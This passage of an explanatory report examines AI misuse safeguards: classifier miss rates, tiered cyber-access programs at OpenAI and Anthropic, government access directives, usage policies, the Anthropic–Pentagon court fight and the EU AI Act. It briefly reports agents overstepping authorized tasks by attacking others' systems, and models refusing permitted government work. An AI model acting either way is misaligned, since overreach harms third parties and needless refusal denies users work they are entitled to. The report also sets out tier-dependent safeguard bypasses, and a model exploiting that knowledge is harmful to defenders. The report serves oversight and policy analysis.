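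On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause is separate from a delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) attributes that delay mainly to work on securing the model's weights and improving its alignment.

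In June, Anthropic dealt with imprecise classifiers by blocking more requests, and released the model. In November it held back the models instead. One possible reason is that blocking more requests does not stop an attacker who can bypass the classifier altogether, and a bypass does more damage when the model is more capable. The pause also means that an inadequate classifier now keeps the models from every potential user, including those who would never have triggered it.

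### Misuse that company reports cannot count

Anthropic can count how often its classifiers trigger, how many known attacks they stop in a test, and how these numbers change after an update. It cannot count the malicious sessions that nobody noticed. To see how much this matters, suppose that the earlier example had 1,000 malicious sessions instead of 100, and that the classifier caught only 99 of them:

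| | Example with 100 malicious sessions | Example with 1,000 malicious sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions flagged | 99 | 99 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 39,996 | 39,960 |
| All flagged sessions | 40,095 | 40,059 |
| Malicious sessions missed | 1 | 901 |

These numbers are also invented. The provider sees almost identical totals with either classifier, although one misses 1 percent of malicious sessions and the other misses 90 percent. A report that 4 percent of sessions triggered a safeguard is therefore good evidence of how much the safeguard inconveniences users, but hardly any evidence of how well it prevents misuse.

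A provider can look afterward for some of the cases it missed. Anthropic keeps all traffic to models of this class for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests, and says it will not use the data for training. This may reveal an attacker who looked innocent in each conversation, but investigators still have to recognize the pattern, and business customers lose some privacy. Attacks by testers give a better estimate of the miss rate, but only for the methods they try, and attackers who find new methods have no reason to report them.

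The company also chooses what to publish. Amodei conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" in Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, access to its models similar to an employee's. These evaluators may find weaknesses that the company missed or left out of its reports, but they too can count only the misuse that somebody detects.

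## Models whose limits depend on who is asking

An intruder and a maintainer can send the same request, but a provider may still be able to tell them apart by checking, for example, whether they work for a security company. Some providers therefore offer access tiers, which are levels of permitted use for users who meet stated conditions.

### Why facts about the user help

In the earlier example of 1,000 identical requests to find a security flaw, 990 came from maintainers and 10 from intruders. A filter that judged only the wording stopped 9 intruders but also turned away 891 maintainers. If the provider checks who is asking, and we assume for illustration that 90 percent of maintainers pass but only 10 percent of intruders do, it still stops 9 intruders but turns away only 99 maintainers.

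The check improves on the filter only because maintainers pass it more often than intruders do.

The 2026 programs build on *structured access*, which Toby Shevlane introduced in 2022. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, summarize it as a developer offering a model's capabilities through a controlled interface, so that it can enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. A developer can do this with any hosted model, even if all users face the same limits. Access tiers go further by setting different limits for different users. A provider can relax its filters for some users, give them a model trained to refuse less, or perhaps one day switch on modules like those in GRAM.

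### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, alongside its model GPT-5.3-Codex. In April it announced it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The program is now part of Daybreak, the company's suite of security products, and since August it has had two tiers above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analyzing malware and responding to break-ins, and Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research.

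The table shows what each tier offered in late November, according to OpenAI. "Reduced" means that the model refuses less security work.

| Models | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and supported earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced | Reduced |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organization also has Red | Reduced |
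| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced, with separate approval |

Blue therefore makes no difference on the newest general models. This matters most to independent researchers, because individuals can apply only for Blue. In August, OpenAI had said both tiers were open to approved individuals.

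An individual applicant must be at least 18, live in a region where Daybreak is available, have a paid plan and pass an identity check. The applicant also needs a hardware security key, a small device that must be present at login. The secret inside the key cannot be copied, so a stolen password alone is not enough to log in. A passkey stored on a phone does not count. Existing users had until October 1 to meet the security requirements, and anyone who later stops meeting them can lose access and have to verify their identity again. Organizations go through a separate review, which may cover their security expertise and planned work.

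Once an organization is approved, an administrator still has to turn Daybreak on for particular employees or software projects. In the Codex coding app, the user also has to turn on a setting that is off by default, and software that uses the API must generally request Daybreak in each call. These steps keep the weaker safeguards from applying to employees who don't need them, or to routine work by those who do.

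Approved organizations may not resell access or build it into products for their customers. Without this rule, thousands of people whom OpenAI had never checked could get access because one company had a good record. The rule also covers harmless services, so a security firm that wants to serve customers through the model has to go through a separate partner program.

The checks can fail. OpenAI said on a help page that it had fixed a technical problem in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. "This was our error," it wrote, and it invited those users to apply again without promising to approve them. It did not explain what had gone wrong or how many accounts were affected. OpenAI had probably approved some accounts without checking them properly, since it responded by removing access.

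### One request at three tiers

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how several models responded to the same request for a program that would get past the password prompts on Macs and decrypt Chrome's stored cookies. Cookies can keep people logged in to websites, so a thief could use such a program to take over accounts, while a professional security tester could use it to show a client what a thief might do.

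- **Standard:** GPT-5.6 Sol refused.
- **Blue:** GPT-5.6 Sol refused again.
- **Red:** GPT-5.6-Cyber began explaining a method. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber, also available in this tier, refused.

Blue did not help because it removed only the system-level safeguards that screen requests, not the model's own training to refuse. Training had also made GPT-5.6-Cyber refuse less and improved some of its hacking skills.

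OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting around a login or gaining extra privileges on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with standard safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3 percent and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0 percent. The requests are the kind Red is meant for, so Blue's small effect on them doesn't mean it is useless.

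OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an earlier example of what the middle tier can add. A user asked for code that demonstrates a published security flaw. By default, GPT-5.5 would not write it, although it might offer something safer, such as a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions of the software. For a user with trusted access, the same model wrote the code and tested it, but would not run the attack on a live website. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would do that.

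Nothing in that last request showed who owned the website. OpenAI forbids users to test systems without permission, but the model could not confirm that the user had permission. The provider can verify who is asking, but it still largely relies on the user's word about who owns the computer being tested.

### Anthropic's Project Glasswing

While OpenAI's program began with an application process open to individuals, Anthropic began by choosing organizations. In April 2026, it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at hacking for general release and offered it to selected partners so they could use it to secure their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 launch partners besides Anthropic, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical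 software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On June 2 it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, many of them in industries such as power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

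Admitting organizations because their software is important is different from admitting anyone who passes an identity check. It gives the model to those who can protect the most people by fixing a flaw, and large, well-known organizations are presumably less likely than anonymous applicants to misuse it. But it leaves out trustworthy defenders whose software is less important. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools.

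In October it moved to open applications. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers, each with access to Mythos 5.1 as well as other models. The program had previously given vetted professionals fewer restrictions on less capable models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page, gives the conditions:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
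|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids and bank transfers |
| Who can apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

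Applicants need stronger evidence for each successive tier. Individuals applying for Defense Access show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can show a recognized accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. Smaller firms without these need at least a year of business registration, two testers with professional certificates, and proof of recent work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

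Members of Project Glasswing moved to Specialized Access, the highest tier. Many of them joined to find and fix flaws in their own software, a purpose that would normally qualify a new applicant only for Defense Access. Organizations that Anthropic chose early may therefore keep an advantage that similar organizations cannot now get by applying.

### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government export control directive that restricted access to both models by nationality. Willison (2026) quotes the company's statement that no foreign national could use them, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The directive did not give details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the directive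 came from the Commerce Department.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, even though the order did not apply to Americans. A provider can enforce a limit based on a fact about its users only if it has already collected that fact, and few people expect to prove their nationality to use a chatbot.

On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for what Anthropic called a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. A source told Reuters that the group had more than 100 members, many of them Fortune 500 companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 was the less restricted version, but it went to a short list of organizations that the government could review one by one, which is impossible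 for a public model.

Hours earlier that day, OpenAI had announced that it was limiting access to its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the government's request. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it at first. An executive order earlier that month had set up a voluntary process for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release, but officials were still working out the details. OpenAI complied but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default."

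The government lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models on July 1. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce." OpenAI had said it hoped to make GPT-5.6 Sol more widely available within weeks, and by August it was offering the model in ChatGPT.

Nationality is weak evidence of what someone will use a model for. The directive excluded foreign maintainers and Anthropic's own foreign staff, but if Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, a US citizen who wanted to attack a hospital could have kept access. The directive makes more sense if it was meant to keep the models from foreign military and intelligence services, which Reuters reported as the administration's concern. Even then, a foreign agency could try to use an American's account.

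### Who gets in and who decides

Access tiers can leave part of the security industry without the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named Bank of America, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Nvidia among the first participants. These companies already have large security teams. A small hospital may need help more, but it is less able to prepare an application or act on what the model finds. Axios also noted that selective access lets the AI companies sell capabilities they consider too dangerous for the public.

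Both companies have since tried to reach smaller defenders. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support for essential services. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government for protecting civilian infrastructure. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched free security scans for open-source projects, which let maintainers benefit from its strongest models without having the dangerous capability themselves. These measures help with cost and expertise, but they don't help qualified researchers in regions where Daybreak is unavailable or individuals who need a tier reserved for organizations.

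Critics also worry that the selection is arbitrary. OpenAI says that it should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves," and that it wants objective criteria and automated checks. In Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, criticized the idea of anyone "picking winners and losers." But OpenAI now considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community, which is a matter of judgment. Its support staff cannot overturn a failed identity check or explain why the applicant failed. Anthropic publishes a more detailed list of acceptable evidence and lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but meeting the listed conditions does not guarantee approval.

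Toh and Jain propose that regulators or national AI safety institutes set the access tiers and the evidence each one requires. This would keep a company from setting the conditions for its own market. A system's tier would depend on its capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record. Basic educational models would be open to anonymous users, while only vetted organizations could use the most powerful models.

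The events of June show that public control can be arbitrary too. US Representative Lori Trahan objected that the administration was deciding company by company who could use the newest model, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, saw no factual basis for the action against Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of the research behind it and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. Published criteria, reasons for each refusal and a way to appeal would protect applicants, whoever makes the decision.

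### Privacy, shared accounts and bad insiders

Checking identities and watching for misuse both require information about users. Anthropic normally requires participants to let it retain their data. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French technology publication LeMagIT, describes this as specialists accepting closer surveillance in exchange for models without the usual filters. For a security team, the risk can go beyond personal privacy, because its conversations may describe unrepaired flaws that anyone who stole the records could exploit.

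The companies have started to ease this trade-off. Organizations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can use the program internally without data retention, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would let eligible customers store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. OpenAI requires a separate safety process for organizations that use GPT-6 Cyber under an agreement not to keep data. Under any such arrangement, the provider must still be able to detect misuse, because that ability is much of the justification for relaxing the filters.

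Someone who cannot pass the checks might steal or borrow the account of someone who has passed them. Hardware keys make stolen passwords much less useful, but they don't help if the account's owner lends out the key or lets someone else use a computer that is already logged in. Anthropic's limits on user numbers make widespread sharing harder. If an organization exceeds its limit in either of the two higher tiers on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. Programs that connect to the model are another weak point because they often log in with a stored code that anyone can copy. From December 15, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived codes of this kind, even for Defense Access.

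Verified users with bad aims are a harder problem. A dishonest employee of a testing firm has a real name, a real employer and perhaps a professional certificate. Anthropic requires organizations in the higher tiers to attest that they carry out background checks, but a person without a criminal record can still commit a crime. Anthropic also forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious intent, but an insider can avoid stating their intent.

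The main reply is that verification should deter users who expect to be caught, because the provider knows who they are, can monitor their use and revoke their access, and may be able to help investigators find them. It is less likely to deter someone working for a foreign government that will protect them, or an employee who hides a few malicious requests among hundreds of legitimate ones.

The problem also grows with the program. If 1 in 1,000 approved organizations has an insider who would misuse the model, a program with 200 members would probably have no such insider, but one with 200,000 would have about 200. Anthropic's aim of reaching hundreds of thousands of defenders therefore depends on monitoring users after admission, because even very good vetting will admit some who would misuse the model.

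A model can still cause harm when its user has been vetted. OpenAI warned in August that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. In several tests in 2026, honest testers gave agents authorized tasks, and the agents attacked other people's systems. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to have a separate checker review risky actions and to run the models in isolated environments.

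### What the published figures measure

OpenAI and Anthropic have published no figures that measure how much misuse these programs prevented. OpenAI's completion rates show how much more often a verified user gets an answer. An intruder who obtained Red access would presumably get answers at the same 95 percent rate, since the test does not involve judging the user.

Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found, in the core of one popular operating system, over 400 flaws that could let an attacker gain extra privileges. These results are good reasons to give defenders access, but finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs it and users install the repair. In October Anthropic acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, despite the many vulnerabilities found.

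Models still refuse some honest users, and these refusals are also poorly documented. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across leading models, but gave no number. Anthropic warns approved users that its safeguards may still block permitted work.

Providers could publish how many applications they reject, how many accounts they later suspend for misuse, and how many of those accounts belonged to verified users. They could also estimate how often dishonest applicants are approved by hiring testers to apply with false credentials, similar to the tests ARI proposed for DNA suppliers. The case for access tiers depends on that rate. Measuring prevented misuse would still require knowing what rejected dishonest applicants did next, since some will have found another model.

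## Use limits in contracts and in law

Users of the least restricted models must also accept rules that no filter enforces, such as OpenAI's ban on testing systems without permission. People who use ordinary hosted models agree to similar rules when they open an account. These rules can address a user's purpose directly, but they work only if people obey them or somebody catches those who don't.

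### What the terms forbid and whom they bind

A usage policy is a provider's contractual rules on what its models may be used for. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers. They commonly prohibited fraud, harassment, malware and disinformation, and generally had a catch-all ban on anything illegal. The details varied widely. Stability AI listed more than 45 forbidden uses, while the license for Falcon 180B, an open-weight model, forbade little more than harming minors, spreading disinformation and harassing people. Eight of the 30 prohibited uses such as legal, medical and financial advice.

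These rules apply to users, so they can differ from what developers train a model to do. Klyman notes that many developers train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text. A model's documentation may also list uses that the developer considers out of scope, but such a list is normally not a contract.

A contract binds the people who accept it. With a hosted model, that is the account holder, and a business that builds a product on the model usually has to hold its own customers to the same rules. With an open-weight model, the rules are in the license, which lets people copy and use the weights on certain conditions. Some licenses require anyone who passes the model on to include the same conditions. But a person who downloads a copy without the license may never have agreed to its terms.

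A large customer may also be subject to different rules from the published ones. Klyman warned that a weapons manufacturer could privately negotiate a more permissive contract while regulators and the public assumed that the published ban still held. Court records have since confirmed that such arrangements exist. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the US military permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, both of which its ordinary policy restricted.

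Developers have rewritten many of their rules since the survey. Anthropic and other companies banned political campaigning and lobbying in 2024, but Anthropic's September 2025 policy mainly targets deceptive or disruptive political uses. OpenAI's October 2025 policy allows tailored legal and medical advice if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It also forbids customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment without human review. Both companies have partly replaced bans on certain subjects with conditions on how people use the models for them.

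Some developers of open-weight models have dropped use restrictions altogether. DeepSeek's 2024 terms forbade content that endangered national security or damaged the honor of the state, among other things. In January 2025 the company released its R1 model under the MIT license, a standard software license that forbids no particular uses. OpenAI chose the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license for the open-weight models it released that August.

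### How providers find and punish breaches

Suppose two companies use AI to write fake product reviews, one with a hosted model and the other with an open-weight model on its own computers. The hosted model's provider might notice hundreds of similar reviews from one account. It can then warn the company, limit its requests or close the account. The developer of the open-weight model sees none of the reviews. If somebody reports them, the developer still has to identify the company, show which model it used and probably go to court.

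Klyman found that nobody had yet tested in court whether developers could enforce the use restrictions in Responsible AI Licenses, a family of licenses for open models. Few people had the job of enforcing them. But he also argued that a restriction can deter people without enforcement, because most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule. For example, a company might comply because its lawyers check every license before a product ships. The same rule is unlikely to deter someone already committing fraud.

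Providers of hosted models can enforce their rules much more easily, but outsiders know little about how often they do. Klyman cites a 2023 index of ten leading developers. All ten published their permitted and prohibited uses, but only three disclosed how they enforced these rules, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish reports on some of the accounts they have banned. These reports are evidence that the companies enforce their rules, but they don't establish what share of breaches the companies find.

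Stricter enforcement usually means more monitoring and more wrongful refusals. Broad policies can also deter researchers from testing models for dangerous flaws. None of the seven major developers in a study Klyman cites gave researchers a comprehensive exemption, and more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for one.

Governments differ on whether a provider must enforce its own rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their usage policies to the authorities and to companies that build on the models, but not to enforce those policies. Rules China adopted in 2023 require providers to act against users who break the law, for example by issuing warnings or suspending the service.

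### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic remove the remaining restrictions in its usage policy, and the dispute went to court. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the facts.

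US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov models, which were made for national security work. The policy for this work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin called the policy "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change a model or switch it off after delivery.

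In fall 2025, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to operate weapons without human control, given the consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. For example, an official who may lawfully read scattered public records about one person might be able to use a model to compile profiles of millions.

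The Pentagon held that the law and the elected government, not a supplier, should determine how the military fights. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. According to Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, Anthropic had said that the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to either restriction. That would be a serious drawback in combat. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, similarly argues that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

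Anthropic and the Pentagon may have disagreed less about what the military should do than about who should decide. A Pentagon spokesman said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would permit a kind of surveillance that is illegal today if Congress or the government's own lawyers later allowed it, while Anthropic's two restrictions would have stayed in place.

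On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which could force it to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

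### Two designations and two rulings

The Pentagon used two laws: Section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, which Congress first enacted in 2010 to protect military computer systems from sabotage, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
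| Court | Northern District of California, Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit, three judges |
| Decision | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful by 2 to 1, September 25, 2026 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Evidence of a security risk | Inadequate | Ample |
| Anthropic's chance to respond | Inadequate | Adequate |

Section 3252 defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin read this as including covert acts such as hacking, but not a supplier's open insistence on its contract terms. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It dropped that argument because Anthropic had no access to the deployed models, and argued instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied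 that many other software suppliers could do the same, and that the military tested every new Claude model before using it. She concluded that Anthropic differed from other suppliers only in having asked questions and publicly explained its refusal.

The government's conduct also made its fears hard to believe. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he called it a danger. The day after the Pentagon formalized the designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. An intelligence official should have assessed the risk, but Michael did so while negotiating with Anthropic.

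Lin struck down the designation, the government-wide ban and the order to military contractors. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier. According to *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (Guariglia, 2026), Lin left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Guariglia works for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported Anthropic in court.

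In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority pointed to restrictions built into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas military operation, and concluded that it was up to the president and the defense secretary to weigh such risks. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

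That concern applies better to refusals built into a model than to the two clauses in the contract. Lin describes an incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic then helped fix the problem. The contract clauses could not have caused such a refusal. But a clause can disrupt an operation if the military and its supplier disagree about what it covers, or if a contractor stops work for fear of violating it.

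The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but the courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the D.C. Circuit relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had described the threats it meant. The industry association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

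On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

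### What the limits changed in practice

In both cases, the courts decided how far the government may go in punishing a supplier that insists on its terms. Neither case was about a breach of the usage policy. Anthropic did not accuse the military of using Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and it had no way to find out whether the military had done so. The courts did not decide whether a supplier can make the military obey terms it has signed.

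The military has since replaced Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials were rushing to complete the switch and had begun deploying other advanced models tuned for military use. In early October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but took longer because Claude was part of so many systems, including one that sorts and analyzes intelligence. Meanwhile, it expanded its work with Google, xAI and OpenAI.

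No public evidence shows that the two restrictions prevented any particular surveillance program or weapon. They may have influenced decisions while they were in force, since officials who know that a contract forbids something may not propose it. But the restrictions had nothing to prevent if the Pentagon really had no interest in either use, and if it was interested, it can now turn to suppliers with other terms. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal included safeguards, which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo.

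The main measurable effects were on Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of government measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, although Lin's earlier temporary order had blocked many of those measures since March. Other suppliers now have reason to expect that they could lose more than the contract if they insist on similar terms.

### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

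A law can bind people who never signed a contract with the model's provider. The EU's AI Act does this partly through a product's intended purpose, which is the use the provider intends for an AI system, including its context and conditions. This purpose is defined by the provider's instructions, technical documents, and advertising and sales materials. Like theories of function that count only the designer's intention, this definition gives little weight to what users do.

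A system's intended purpose largely determines which duties apply. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as grading students, assessing creditworthiness and filtering job applications, and generally treats systems intended for them as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, test the systems, keep records and make human oversight possible. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants therefore knows before it starts that these duties will apply.

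A general-purpose model has no such purpose, or has too many. If its developer had to treat it as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, the developer would also have to test it for nearly every other use on the list. If the developer could avoid the duties by not naming a purpose, nobody would be responsible for a hiring tool built on the model. The Act tries to solve this by giving developers of general-purpose models a separate set of duties and making whoever turns a model into a high-risk system responsible for that system.

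### A hiring tool built against the provider's rules

Suppose a provider sells a general-purpose assistant and clearly forbids customers to use it for hiring. A recruitment agency buys access anyway, sets the assistant up to rank job applicants, and offers the result to employers under its own name.

The agency has broken its contract, so the provider can close its account. The agency has also changed the system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Under Article 25 of the Act, the agency therefore becomes the provider of the hiring tool, and the company that made the assistant is no longer the provider of that system. If the agency had instead built its own tool on the bare model, it would have been the provider from the start.

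| Duty | Who carries it |
|---|---|
| Manage the hiring tool's risks, test it, document it and enable human oversight | The agency |
| Check that the tool complies with the Act and register it | The agency |
| Tell applicants that the tool helps make decisions about them | The employers that use it |
| Document the underlying model and publish a summary of its training data | The model's developer |
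| Give the agency the information and technical help it needs to comply | Nobody, if the original provider clearly ruled out high-risk uses |

The last row follows from an exception in Article 25. Normally, the original provider has to cooperate with whoever takes over its role, for example by handing over documents and giving reasonable technical access. It does not have to if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear ban on using the system for hiring presumably meets that condition.

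The agency may then be unable to do what the law requires, even if this seems fair to a provider whose customer ignored its rules. For instance, the agency can test the tool's answers for bias against older applicants, but it may need the provider's help to learn why they are biased or to correct the model. A law-abiding business would probably choose a provider that permits use in hiring, but one that expects nobody to check might carry on, and the job applicants would bear the risk.

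The exception also gives providers a reason to write broad bans, whether or not they enforce them. A provider could forbid all high-risk uses, avoid the duty to cooperate, and still earn money from customers who ignore the ban. The definition of intended purpose offers some protection, because it takes advertising into account. A provider that forbids use in hiring in its terms but promotes its assistant to recruiters will find it hard to argue that it clearly ruled out that use.

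The duties for the hiring tool do not apply yet. Amendments in 2026 postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, including Article 25 as it applies to those uses. Until then, rejected applicants have to rely on other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these since August 2, 2026. For models already on the market when these duties began, developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

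### Regulating uses or regulating models

The AI Act regulates both the uses of AI and general-purpose models themselves, two approaches that many people treat as alternatives. The Commission's 2021 proposal dealt almost entirely with uses. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models, arguing that the risk lies in how people apply AI.

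Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, made a similar argument in 2024 against a California bill on advanced models. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that a motor's manufacturer cannot make sure nobody builds a bomb with it, so lawmakers should regulate the bomb. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill, partly because it applied to large models whether or not people used them in high-risk settings.

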